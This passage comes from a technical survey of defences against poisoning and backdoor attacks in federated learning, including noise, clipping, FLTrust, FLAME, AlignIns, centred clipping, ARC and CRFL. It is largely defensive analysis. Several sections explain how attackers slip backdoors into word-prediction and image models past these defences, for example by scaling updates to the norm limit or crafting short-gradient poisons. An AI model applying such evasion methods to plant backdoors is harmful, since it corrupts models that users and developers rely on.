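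Noise also reduces the model's accuracy. With 100 clients per round and a limit of 3, one client can move the average by at most 0.03. If the server adds noise of 0.03 to each parameter to match, the noise has a total norm of about 6.3 in the digit classifier with 44,426 parameters. If honest updates have norm 2 and are at right angles to one another, their average has a norm of only 0.2, about a thirtieth of the noise. Training can tolerate some of this noise because most of it falls in directions that hardly affect the model's predictions. Larger rounds need less noise because $B/m$ is smaller. With 10,000 clients, the norm of the noise would be about three times that of the honest average.

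An attacker gains a further advantage by pushing in the same direction over many rounds. Its total push grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the total random noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 rounds in this example, the attacker has pushed by 3 and the noise in that direction is typically about 0.3. The server therefore has to track the total privacy loss over all rounds and add enough noise to keep it low.

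### Noise that carries no guarantee

Sun and colleagues added noise because a clipping limit of 5 did not stop the attack on its own, and they did not intend the noise to protect privacy. They called the method "weak" differential privacy and used just enough noise to stop the attack in their experiment, but they offered no rule for choosing the amount.

The paper's experiments added noise of 0.025 per parameter. The text calls this value the variance, but a figure labels it $\sigma$, which usually means the standard deviation. If it is the standard deviation, a single attacker among 30 clients could move the average nearly seven times as much as the noise did in one round. If it is the variance, the two effects were about equal. In either case, the attacker took part in every round, so its changes could accumulate faster than the noise.

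In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) explain why such noise gives no meaningful guarantee. By the simplest accounting, the $\varepsilon$ values for each round add up, so 300 rounds at $\varepsilon = 1$ give a total of 300. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the weak method doesn't choose its noise to meet any total. Even if it stops one attack, it may not stop another.

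### What noise achieved in experiments

Naseri and colleagues compared weak noise with client-level privacy that was properly accounted for. They divided handwritten digits among 2,400 clients and picked 24 per round for 300 rounds, always including one attacker. The attacker tried to make the model read any digit as a zero if one corner pixel was white.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
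|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Limit of 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Limit of 5 with weak noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Limit of 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Client-level privacy, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 38% | 83% |
| Client-level privacy, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 6% | 78% |

They conclude that differential privacy defends better than norm bounding. On digits, this holds only for the looser limit. A limit of 3 with no noise stopped the attack almost as well as the strict privacy setting, and the model was 12 points more accurate. The limit of 3 also did better than a limit of 5 with weak noise.

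The case for noise is somewhat stronger on other datasets, though Naseri and colleagues report only one clipping limit for each. In word prediction on Reddit posts, three backdoors succeeded 60 to 70% of the time with a limit of 10. Weak noise lowered this to between 55 and 60%, and client-level privacy with $\varepsilon = 1.2$ lowered it to between 39 and 50%. Main-task accuracy fell from about 20% to 17% and 16% respectively. On tweets, strict privacy cut the success rate from 95% to 15%, but the model then classified only 55% of ordinary tweets correctly, barely better than guessing between positive and negative.

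The stated $\varepsilon$ also does not really cover the attacker in these tests. The accounting assumes that the server picks clients at random, so a client in the digit experiment would take part in about three of the 300 rounds, but the attacker took part in all of them. The drop from 88% to 6% is therefore an experimental result for this attack, without a formal guarantee.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested client-level privacy on word prediction, with 1,000 clients per round. The attackers knew the limit on update length and scaled their updates to fit. The backdoor still worked in a single round when 5% of the clients were malicious, although some trigger sentences worked much better than others. At the limit of 15 used in the noise tests, those 50 clients could together move the average by up to 0.75. Five of the ten sentences needed updates longer than that and dropped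 out of these tests.

Settings strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did. At a noise level of 0.1, the backdoor still reached 25% success. This agrees with the digit results above, where a tighter limit helped more than added noise.

### Noise on the client's side

Clients can also clip gradients and add noise to them while they train, which Hong and colleagues call gradient shaping. This limits how much any one training example can affect the model, and it makes the gradients of poisoned examples more similar in length and direction to those of clean examples.

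The defence worked well against a single poisoned example. In a test on shopping records, the attacker tried to make the model misclassify one chosen record. Clipping alone cut the success rate from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost almost half its accuracy. A setting with noise reduced the attack's success rate by the same amount, and the model lost 15% of its accuracy.

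Several poisoned examples were much harder to stop, because their clipped gradients add up as the clipped updates of several malicious clients do. On the shopping records, tighter clipping raised the average number of poisoned examples an attacker needed from about one to more than five, but the attack still succeeded over 94% of the time. Adding enough noise to bring this down to 7% reduced the model's accuracy by three quarters. Hong and colleagues point out that honest gradients shrink as the model learns while the noise stays the same. They suggest adjusting the noise to the average gradient, although that would give up the privacy guarantee.

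The defence is also more effective when poisoned examples have unusually long gradients, but an attacker can design examples with shorter ones. Jagielski and colleagues found that a standard backdoor had little effect on a model trained with clipping. They then designed poisoned examples with shorter gradients, aimed in the direction where the model's parameters vary least between training runs. Clipping weakened the effect of these examples less.

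All of this assumes that attackers follow the training procedure. Naseri and colleagues tested noise added by clients both with and without that assumption. When every client, including the attackers, followed the procedure with $\varepsilon = 3$ for its own data, the digit backdoor succeeded only 10% of the time. When only the honest clients followed it, the backdoor succeeded more often than with no defence. The procedure restricts how far honest clients can move the model, so clients that ignore it have more influence. Noise that clients add themselves therefore helps attackers who control their own software.

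### Comparing each update with a trusted one

Tests of direction usually rely on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Lengthening or shortening an update doesn't change its cosine similarity to another update, so the measure can detect an update that points in an unusual direction but stays within a norm bound. It misses an update that is unusual only in its length, which a norm bound can catch.

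Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, measure direction against an update that the server computes from a reference set of about 100 clean examples. In each round, the server trains on this set to get its own update $\Delta_0$ and gives each client a trust score

$$s_k = \max(0,\ \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)) .$$

It then rescales every client's update to the norm of its own update and takes the average weighted by trust:

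$$\frac{1}{\sum_j s_j}\sum_k s_k\, \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k .$$

If the server's update has norm 2, an attacker's update of norm 20 shrinks to 2, as it would under clipping. An update of norm 0.5 grows to 2, because Cao and colleagues expect short updates to come mostly from honest clients. Any update more than 90 degrees from the server's gets a weight of zero.

They tested both parts on digits divided unevenly among 100 clients, 20 of which were malicious and sent enlarged backdoor updates. When the server didn't adjust the length of updates, the attack raised the model's error rate from 5% to 94%. The error rate was 6% when the server only shortened long updates and 5% when it also lengthened short ones, so ordinary clipping at the reference norm would have done nearly as well here. The direction test was also necessary, because when the server let negative scores count,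 the error rate rose to 90% under untargeted attacks and to 28% with no attack. In later experiments on intrusion detection, described below, a direction test rather than the norm bound resisted an attacker who had adapted to the defence.

On CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, the enlarged backdoor succeeded 2% of the time against FLTrust, compared with 96% against both the trimmed mean and the median of each parameter. An untargeted attacker who knew the method and every honest update raised the error rate only from 18% to 20%. Every client took a single training step between reports, which made these tests easier than much of federated learning because honest updates had less time to diverge.

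The method depends on how well the reference set represents the clients' data. Suppose nine honest clients each have a trust score of 0.3, and an attacker knows the direction of the server's update. If the attacker's score is $c$, its weight is $c/(2.7+c)$, and the part of its update at right angles to the server's has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times the reference norm. With $c$ around 0.65, the attacker can push the model sideways by about 15% of the reference norm in one round, compared with at most 10% in an equally weighted average clipped at the same norm. If the honest clients' data differ more from the reference set and their scores fall to 0.1, the attacker's share of the total weight rises and it can push the model sideways by 32%.

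Cao and colleagues measured the effect of an unrepresentative reference set by taking more of its examples from one class. On CIFAR-10, a balanced set has 10% from each class. With 40% from one class, the error rate under the adaptive attack was 27%, and with 60% it was 68%. With 80%, training failed even without an attacker. Their proof holds for any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that every client's data and the reference set come from the same distribution.

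A company can sometimes collect a good reference set cheaply. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which had employees type with Gboard. But a hundred examples will probably include few or none of the rare cases that only a handful of clients hold, so the server has little basis for judging those clients.

### Comparing the clients with one another

Without trusted data, the server can only compare the clients' submissions with one another or with the shared model. *FLAME* computes the angle between every pair of submissions and looks for one dense cluster that contains more than half of the clients. It discards everything outside the cluster, including updates that carry several different backdoors. Methods that always split clients into two groups may put some attackers in with the honest clients, a weakness that *FLAME* avoids.

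The server then clips the remaining updates at the median norm of all updates, including the discarded ones, so that the median still reflects honest norms if the filter has removed honest clients by mistake. For example, in a round of ten clients with three attackers, the filter might keep six clients, including all three attackers. The attackers would make up half of the remaining group, but only three tenths of the norms used for the median.

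An update's length may also affect the direction test. *FLAME* describes measuring angles between updates, but its published algorithm measures angles between whole models. If the shared model has norm 50, adding a perpendicular update of norm 2 turns it by 2.3 degrees, and adding one of norm 20 turns it by 22 degrees. An enlarged update could therefore stand out by its angle as well as its length, while one of normal length would be harder to distinguish.

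Finally, the server adds noise to every parameter with standard deviation $\lambda$ times the median norm, where

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}} .$$

*FLAME* presents this as enough noise to make the model free of backdoors, with a proof for linear models and experiments for neural networks. But with $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\lambda$ is about 1.6. In a model with 44,426 parameters, the total noise would then be about 340 times as long as a typical update, which would prevent the model from learning anything. The paper reports a negligible loss of accuracy on images, word prediction and network intrusion detection, so the noise must have been far weaker, and by the same formula $\varepsilon$ must have been far too large for a useful guarantee. The filter and the clipping therefore probably provide most of the protection. In the benchmark by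 Zhang and colleagues, the combination of filter, clipping and noise clearly helped but didn't remove backdoors altogether.

The cluster rule in *FLAME* implicitly assumes that more than half of the clients are honest and similar enough to form a single group, although the paper claims to make no assumption about how data are distributed among clients. If 60% of honest clients type in one language and 40% in another, the server may discard the second group's updates in every round. If the honest clients are too varied to form any large cluster, the filter has no reliable group of updates to keep.

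AlignIns, a newer method, also looks at individual parameters. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, argue that cosine similarity can miss a backdoor because an update's largest entries dominate the measure. Suppose an update has ten entries of size 30 and 990 of size 1. If an attacker reverses the sign of 300 small entries, the cosine similarity to the original is still 0.94, but only 70% of the signs match.

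AlignIns tests the direction of each update in two ways. The first test measures the cosine similarity between the update and the current shared model. The second finds the majority sign of each parameter across all updates, then checks what share of the update's largest entries match the majority. The server discards updates that score unusually far above or below the median on either test. It then clips the remaining updates at their own median norm, to limit enlarged updates that point in an acceptable direction. Excluding the discarded updates from that median is better if the filter works, but including them, as *FLAME* does, is safer if it doesn't.

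Xu and colleagues report that AlignIns was more robust than earlier defences, with both similar and heterogeneous clients. However, its rejection rule divides each client's distance from the median by the standard deviation, which attackers can inflate just as they can with norms. If 20% of the clients are malicious and all have the same extreme value, none of them can score more than 2.5, so a cut-off of 3 would let them all through.

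Heterogeneous clients also make the majority sign less informative. In the extreme case, the signs of honest clients' updates are like independent coin tosses, and 20 coordinated attackers among 100 clients would determine the majority sign for about 98% of the parameters. The attackers would then agree with the majority far more often than honest clients do, so the test could catch them, but only if the server had set the cut-off below 2.5. Real updates have more in common than this, especially early in training. Near convergence, when backdoors last longest, updates have much less of a shared direction to be compared with.

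## What can be proved when some clients are malicious and the honest ones differ?

A server that rejects unusual updates can mistake an honest client with unusual data for an attacker. Theorists have proved that no test can eliminate this problem and have calculated a lower bound on the error that remains. In theory, some forms of clipping come close to that bound.

### The Byzantine model

The proofs mostly assume the older form of distributed training, in which all $n$ clients send one gradient per round. Up to $f$ of the clients are Byzantine. They can send anything, coordinate with one another, and see what every honest client sends. The server knows an upper limit for $f$, but not which clients are malicious.

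Each client $i$ has a loss $L_i(w)$, the error of the model $w$ on that client's data. The server tries to minimise $L_H$, the average loss of the honest clients. This minimum is hard to find for neural networks, so most theorems only guarantee a model where the gradient of $L_H$ is close to zero, so that small steps barely reduce $L_H$.

The honest clients may differ, but only by a bounded amount:

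$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|\nabla L_i(w)-\nabla L_H(w)\|^2 \le \zeta^2 .$$

$\zeta$ measures how much the honest clients differ, and it is zero when they all have the same data. The malicious clients must also be in the minority, because otherwise they could simulate a complete training run of their own, and the server could not tell which group was honest.

### Why some error is unavoidable

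Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that every training method can be left with a squared gradient norm of at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2 .$$

A model with one parameter shows why. Suppose each client's loss is half the squared distance from a target value set by its data, and the target is 0 for nine clients and 10 for the tenth. If all ten are honest, the best compromise is 1. If the tenth is an attacker that only pretends to have such data, the best value is 0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so it must return the same value. The safest choice is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 either way, and any other choice is further off in one of the two cases. An error of 0.5 gives a squared gradient norm of 0.25. The formula gives a slightly lower minimum, $0.1 \times 9/4 = 0.225$, because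 $\zeta^2$ is 9 when all ten clients are honest. More rounds or computing power would not help, because the server would still observe the same thing in both cases.

Attackers can exploit the differences between honest clients by copying one of them. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them malicious. They sorted the data by label and gave each honest client a different part. Plain averaging still reached 92.7% accuracy, but taking the median of each parameter reached 64.3%, and Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 37.3%. The median and Krum favour typical updates, and the copies made one client's data look typical. Averaging the updates in random pairs first, a step called bucketing, raised accuracy to 78.6% for the median and 53.2% for Krum.

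Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, use a version of the lower bound for honest clients that differ more when the overall gradient is larger. The limit on their spread is then $\zeta^2 + b^2\|\nabla L_H(w)\|^2$, and the squared gradient norm can't be guaranteed to fall below

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+b^2)f}\,\zeta^2 .$$

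With $b = 0$ and ten clients, the bound is $\zeta^2/32$ for one malicious client and $\zeta^2/2$ for four. It becomes infinite when the malicious share reaches the breakdown point, $1/(2+b^2)$. With $b = 1$, no method can guarantee anything once a third of the clients are malicious.

The minimum disappears if $\zeta$ is zero, meaning that the honest gradients are all zero at the same model. This can happen if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then converge exactly despite attackers, and they believe that most realistic deep learning meets this condition. But their proof also requires $b^2$ to be below $n/(60cf)$, where $c$ measures how badly the server's averaging rule can miss the honest mean. With 10% malicious clients and $c = 10$, a typical honest gradient could differ from the mean by at most 13% of the mean's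 length. A keyboard model is unlikely to meet even the first condition, because people finish the same sentence in different ways, so no single model fits all of them perfectly.

### Centred clipping and momentum

An ordinary norm bound measures each update from zero. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, instead measure it from a reference point $v$ that should lie close to the honest updates. The server clips each client's distance from $v$ and averages the results:

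$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\right).$$

$x_i$ is the vector from client $i$, and the radius $\tau$ limits the distance. The server normally uses the previous round's result as $v$ and applies the formula once. With $v = 0$, the formula is ordinary clipping.

Suppose nine honest clients send the same vector of norm 2 and an attacker sends a huge vector in the opposite direction. Ordinary clipping with a limit of 2 gives an average of norm 1.6, which differs from the honest mean by 0.4. Centred clipping with a radius of 0.5 and a reference point of norm 1.9 in the honest direction gives a vector of norm 1.94, which differs by 0.06.

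Honest gradients vary because each client computes them on a random batch of its data. An attacker can hide small malicious changes within that variation, and these can still add up over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a method that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds can't reliably reach the optimum, even if all honest clients have the same data. In their tests, centred clipping without further protection also lost accuracy against such attacks.

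Their remedy is for each client to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i .$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, this averages roughly the last 100 gradients. Random variation of norm 1 shrinks to 0.1 or less because it keeps changing direction, while a constant push of 0.5 stays at 0.5. A malicious client can ignore the rule and send anything, but honest clients' updates now vary much less, so a harmful update is harder to disguise as one of them.

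Momentum requires clients that take part regularly, because a phone that the server picks once in 800 rounds has no recent gradients to average. The proof also assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout. If attackers could take over different clients in each round, the negative result for methods without memory would apply to every method.

The guarantee for centred clipping covers up to 10% malicious clients. It assumes that the honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution, with an expected squared distance of at most $\rho^2$ between any two. If $\bar{x}$ is their mean, then after $l$ steps

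$$\mathbb{E}\|v_l-\bar{x}\|^2 \le 3\left(9.7\,\frac{f}{n}\right)^{l}\mathbb{E}\|v_0-\bar{x}\|^2 + 4000\,\frac{f}{n}\,\rho^2 .$$

The first term comes from a poor starting point. Each step cuts it by about 90% if 1% of clients are malicious, but by only 3% if 10% are. The second term grows with the malicious share and the honest spread, as the unavoidable error does, but its constant is very large. With 10% malicious clients, the guaranteed error can be 20 times $\rho$. A single honest vector picked at random has an expected squared distance of at most $\rho^2$ from the mean, so the guarantee is stronger than the one for a random honest vector only if fewer than one client in 4,000 is malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues note that they did not try to optimise the constant.

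The experiments went far better than one would expect from the theorem. On CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five to eleven of them malicious, centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every test. All the tests used untargeted attacks and clients with similar data.

One step of the method is enough only if the reference point starts near the honest mean. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) assumes that it is no further from that mean than honest clients typically are, and *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) adds that the radius must also be well chosen. The right radius depends on the honest spread, which the server doesn't know and which changes during training. The proof does not cover setting the radius to the median of the clients' distances from $v$, an obvious choice similar to the median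 norms described earlier.

Clipping also limits an outlier's influence but does not remove it. Suppose the server repeats the step until $v$ stops moving and all honest clients send the same vector. With ten clients, $v$ settles at a distance of $\tau/9$ from that vector if one is an attacker, and $2\tau/3$ if four are. If honest clients differ more, $\tau$ has to be larger, and the error grows with it. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) proves that centred clipping is equivalent to the Huber estimator, a classical method from robust statistics, and shows that this bias can make it fail when there are many outliers and clients differ greatly. The paper's alternative uses a loss that stops growing beyond a certain distance, so very distant vectors have no influence. This removes the bias from distant attackers, but it also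 ignores an honest client that is far from the rest.

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) found that centred clipping could fail when attackers also used the training history.

### Clipping before a robust average

Many researchers clip gradients at a fixed limit and then combine them using a robust rule such as the trimmed mean. Allouah and colleagues proved that this clipping can destroy the robust rule's guarantee. Suppose the limit is $C$ and every honest client sends the same vector of norm $2C$. The honest vectors have zero spread, so a robust rule has to return exactly that vector. After clipping, each honest vector is half as long, so the rule returns half the correct vector.

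The harm in this example is mild, because the model still moves in the right direction. It can be worse if the honest clients' gradients differ. The mean of the gradients (4, 0) and (0, 1) is (2, 0.5), but if the server first clips each gradient to a norm of at most 1, the mean becomes (0.5, 0.5). Clipping has turned the mean by about 31 degrees, and no later step can recover the original direction.

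Clipping also makes honest gradients more alike, which helps a robust rule estimate their mean. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm it does depends on the attack. Allouah and colleagues tested clipping on digit classification with three malicious clients and ten honest ones, each holding examples of about one digit. A clipping limit of 2 worked well when the attackers sent the reverse of the honest average, but the same limit made training fail completely when they trained on wrong labels. Allouah and colleagues suggest that a damaging attack makes honest gradients longer, so a previously reasonable limit cuts off too much of them.

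In a system of 15 clients, none of the four clipping limits tested (0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20) always worked. With three attackers and a Dirichlet split of $\alpha = 0.1$, the best limit was 2, but adding a fourth attacker pushed accuracy at that limit below 50%. When each honest client's data covered little more than one digit, a limit of 20 worked better than 2.

### Adaptive Robust Clipping

Allouah and colleagues therefore let the limit follow the gradients. Their method, Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), works as follows:

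1. The server sorts the $n$ gradients by norm.
2. It calculates $k = \lfloor 2(f/n)(n-f)\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
3. It clips the $k$ longest gradients to the norm of the next longest one.
4. It passes all $n$ gradients to a robust rule.

In the earlier example with norms from 0.8 to 20, assuming one attacker among the ten clients gives $k = 1$, and the server clips the update of norm 20 to 1.6. Assuming two attackers gives $k = 3$ and lowers the limit to 1.2, which also shortens the honest update of norm 1.6. As $f$ approaches half the clients, $k$ approaches $n/2$ and the limit approaches the median norm.

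The formula for $k$ guarantees that at least $f+1$ gradients have norms at or above the limit. At least one of these gradients must be honest, so attackers can't raise the limit above the longest honest norm. The formula also leaves at least one honest gradient unclipped, so the example that defeats a fixed limit no longer applies.

Allouah and colleagues measure a rule's robustness by a number $\kappa$. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean never exceeds $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest vectors from that mean. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, and adding ARC raises $\kappa$ by at most $2f/(n-2f)$, so ARC at most triples $\kappa$ and the guaranteed limit on the error. ARC therefore preserves the guarantee in the sense that the error still has the best possible form.

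The experiments show a much more favourable picture. Allouah and colleagues ran five untargeted attacks, two of which adjusted their strength at every step to do the most damage. They recorded the highest accuracy reached during training under each attack and reported the lowest of the five. On CIFAR-10 with 16 honest clients and one attacker, the results were:

| Robust rule | $\alpha = 0.2$, no clipping | $\alpha = 0.2$, ARC | $\alpha = 0.075$, no clipping | $\alpha = 0.075$, ARC |
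|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Median of each parameter | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Plain averaging without an attacker reached 76.5% accuracy at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 70% at $\alpha = 0.075$, so a single attacker lowered accuracy by seven to ten points even with ARC.

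In digit classification with ten honest clients and one attacker, ARC made little difference at $\alpha = 0.5$ or above. At $\alpha = 0.1$, where clients differed more, it raised accuracy from below 65% to almost 98%. When each honest client held images of about one digit, it raised accuracy from about 15% to more than 85%. With seven attackers, ARC helped even at $\alpha = 0.5$, raising accuracy from below 40% to above 80%.

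These figures use the best accuracy reached during training, and a real server might not know when to stop to get it. All the rules also relied on nearest-neighbour mixing, which first replaces each vector with an average of the vectors closest to it. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) recommends this step over bucketing, because random groups can multiply the malicious share by the group size if every attacker lands in a different group. The tests did not include centred clipping, so they do not show which of the two methods is better.

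Allouah and colleagues attribute the gap between theory and experiment to where training starts. ARC guarantees that the combined gradient is never longer than the longest honest gradient, and other robust rules do not. For example, if two honest clients send (0, 1) and (1, 0) and an attacker sends (1, 1), the median of each parameter is (1, 1), which is longer than either honest gradient. If training starts from a model where the honest gradients are short, ARC limits how quickly an attack can make them grow.

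From this they proved that ARC can do better than the general lower bound when the malicious share is close to the breakdown point. The bound becomes infinite there because it allows arbitrarily long honest gradients, which a good starting model excludes. The argument about the client that favours 10 still holds, so some error remains.

The theorem is a weak numerical explanation of the experiments. With $b = 1$, it guarantees an improvement on the lower bound only if the malicious share is within about 0.04%, in relative terms, of the breakdown point of one third. A share can be that close to one third and still below it only in a system with at least about 2,500 clients. A second part of the theorem covers higher malicious shares, up to one half, and guarantees a finite error where the general bound gives no limit.

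An experiment by Allouah and colleagues supports the explanation more directly. They made the starting model progressively worse by multiplying its parameters by factors from 1 to 5. At the normal starting point, with about one digit per honest client, ARC raised accuracy by about 70 points. At a factor of 5, accuracy reached only about 10% with or without ARC, and it was almost as low with no attacker.

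### When attackers dominate a round

ARC and centred clipping both need malicious clients to be a minority in every round. If the server picks only some clients each round, malicious ones will occasionally be in the majority by chance. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, solve this by clipping the change in each client's gradient.

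The server keeps an estimate $g^k$ of the honest gradient and uses it to move the model from $w^k$ to $w^{k+1}$. The selected clients then report how much their gradients differ between the two models. The server clips these differences, combines them with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate:

$$g^{k+1} = g^k + \mathrm{Agg}\big(\mathrm{clip}_{\lambda}(\nabla L_i(w^{k+1})-\nabla L_i(w^k))\big), \qquad \lambda = a\,\|w^{k+1}-w^k\| .$$

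The limit $\lambda$ is proportional to the model's last step, which suits honest clients because their gradients can't change much if the model hardly moves. If a gradient changes by at most $S$ times the distance moved, the theorem sets $a = 2S$, and honest differences pass unclipped unless the clients also compress them. With $S = 2$, the limit is 0.4 after a step of 0.1, and 0.04 later in training when the steps are down to 0.01. Even if every client selected in a round is malicious, they can therefore do only limited damage in that round, and less as training converges.

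Errors could still build up in the estimate, so in a random share $p$ of rounds the server contacts a larger group and computes a new estimate from full gradients. This group must be large enough to keep attackers in the minority. Part of the guaranteed error vanishes over time. The rest grows with $\zeta^2$ and the malicious share, and roughly in proportion to $1/p$, so the guarantee is weaker if the server contacts the larger group less often.

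Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method on a simple classifier with 15 honest and five malicious clients that all had the same data. The server picked four clients each round. The attackers behaved honestly unless they made up at least three of the four, when they pushed the model back towards its starting point. This would happen in only about 3% of rounds, but without clipping the model never got away from its starting point. With clipping it converged to the exact solution.

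The full method is poorly suited to neural networks because its technique for reducing random variation in the gradients works badly there. For a network trained on digits, Malinovsky and colleagues instead clipped the difference between each client's momentum and the server's last estimate. This version, for which they have no proof, withstood the attack, while none of the robust rules they tested did so without clipping.

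### A certificate against backdoors

The theorems so far concern the honest clients' average loss. CRFL, the defence by Xie and colleagues, gives a guarantee about individual predictions. It clips the shared model, adds noise to make several copies, and takes a vote among their predictions. For a given input, the server can calculate a radius $r$. If the attackers changed each poisoned training example by a vector of norm less than $r$, the result of the vote is the same as it would have been without the attack.

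With $R$ identical attackers, the radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{R\,S\,A}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\left(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2\right)}{2D}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise per parameter, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the vote shares of the two leading answers, adjusted for sampling error. $S$ measures how strongly a change in an example affects its gradient. $A$ is the product of an attacker's weight in the average, the factor by which it enlarges its update, its number of local steps, its learning rate, and the share of its examples it poisons. $D$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as clean training continues after the attack.

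More noise and a wider voting margin increase the radius, while doubling the number of attackers halves it. For example, suppose the vote shares are 0.7 and 0.1, the noise is 0.01 and the model's norm is limited to 10, which gives an $S$ of about 11. If one of ten equally weighted clients enlarges its update tenfold, takes ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and poisons 10% of its examples, the certificate covers changes of norm up to about 0.04, whereas turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of norm 1.

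In theory, the radius grows without limit if clean training goes on long enough. In practice, each later round multiplies $D$ by a factor within a millionth of 1 when the limit on the model's norm is at least five times the noise per parameter. Xie and colleagues found that longer training improved accuracy among the certified predictions but did not increase the largest radius.

The proof assumes a single round of attack, as mentioned earlier, and a convex loss, which excludes most neural networks. Xie and colleagues tested it on logistic regression with digits, handwritten characters and loan data. Their formula for $S$ also assumes that poisoned examples keep their labels, although a backdoor normally depends on changing them. For example, an attacker can label barred sevens as ones without altering the pictures. Xie and colleagues suggest treating such cases as changes to the whole example,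 including its label, but they didn't do this when computing the radii in their experiments.

Adding more noise let Xie and colleagues certify larger radii, but it also made the model classify fewer inputs correctly. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found the same trade-off when it tested the defence against other attacks.

### Convergence does not rule out a backdoor

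A convergence theorem can hold for a model that contains a backdoor, because the theorem limits the honest clients' average loss, which depends only on their own data. A backdoor on inputs that none of them have does not change that loss. Even if one honest example in 10,000 is a barred seven and the backdoor raises the loss on it by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005. These theorems do limit the damage from untargeted attacks, which have to raise the average loss noticeably to succeed. In their paper on centred clipping, Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors "orthogonal" to the attacks they study and an open challenge.

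The condition that makes exact convergence possible may also help a backdoor attacker. A model large enough to fit every honest client's data can usually do so with many different parameter settings, whose outputs match on that data but may differ on other inputs. Some of these settings contain backdoors, and the theorems don't distinguish them from the clean ones. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that wider image networks and larger language models were easier to backdoor.

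## What do these defences cost honest clients whose data are unusual?

Clipping and rejection reduce the influence of every client with a long update, including honest clients whose data differ from the rest. The earlier one-parameter example, in which nine clients have a target of 0 and the tenth has a target of 10, shows how much this can harm such a client. If the parameter is $x$, each of the nine has the loss $x^2/2$ and sends the gradient $x$, while the tenth has the loss $(x-10)^2/2$ and sends $x-10$. Training settles where the gradients add up to zero.

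Without a defence, the model settles where $9x + (x-10) = 0$, which is at $x = 1$. If the server clips gradients at 1, the tenth client's gradient shrinks to $-1$, and the model settles where $9x - 1 = 0$, at $x = 1/9$. A limit of 5 gives $x = 5/9$, and any limit of 9 or more leaves the result at 1.

| Rule | Model settles at | Loss of each of the nine | Loss of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 0.50 | 40.5 |
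| Clipping at 5 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 44.6 |
| Clipping at 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 48.9 |
| Rejecting the tenth client | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |

Each defence helps the nine similar clients a little, but the tenth loses more than the nine gain combined. Clipping limits an attacker in the same way. If the tenth client were malicious and multiplied its gradient by 100, it would pull an undefended model to 9.2, but with clipping at 1 the model would still settle at 1/9. The server can't limit the attacker without also limiting the honest client, because the two can send identical gradients.

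Having more unusual clients helps them only slightly until they become the majority. With three clients at 10 and seven at 0, the plain average is 3 and clipping at 1 gives 0.43. With six at 10 and four at 0, the plain average is 6 and clipping gives 9.3. A tight limit makes the average behave much like a median, which follows the larger group.

### When clipping biases the model

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, worked out how far clipping can move the point where ordinary training on one dataset settles. If every step uses the exact gradient of the whole loss, clipping only slows training down, because it doesn't change the gradient's direction and the gradient becomes shorter than the clipping limit near the optimum.

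If each step uses a random example, clipping can introduce a permanent error. Single examples may have long gradients even where the average gradient is zero, and clipping then upsets the balance between them. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared distance of the single gradients from their mean, and $c$ the clipping limit. Koloskova and colleagues proved that training reaches a point where the norm of the true gradient is about

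$$\min\left(\sigma,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\right),$$

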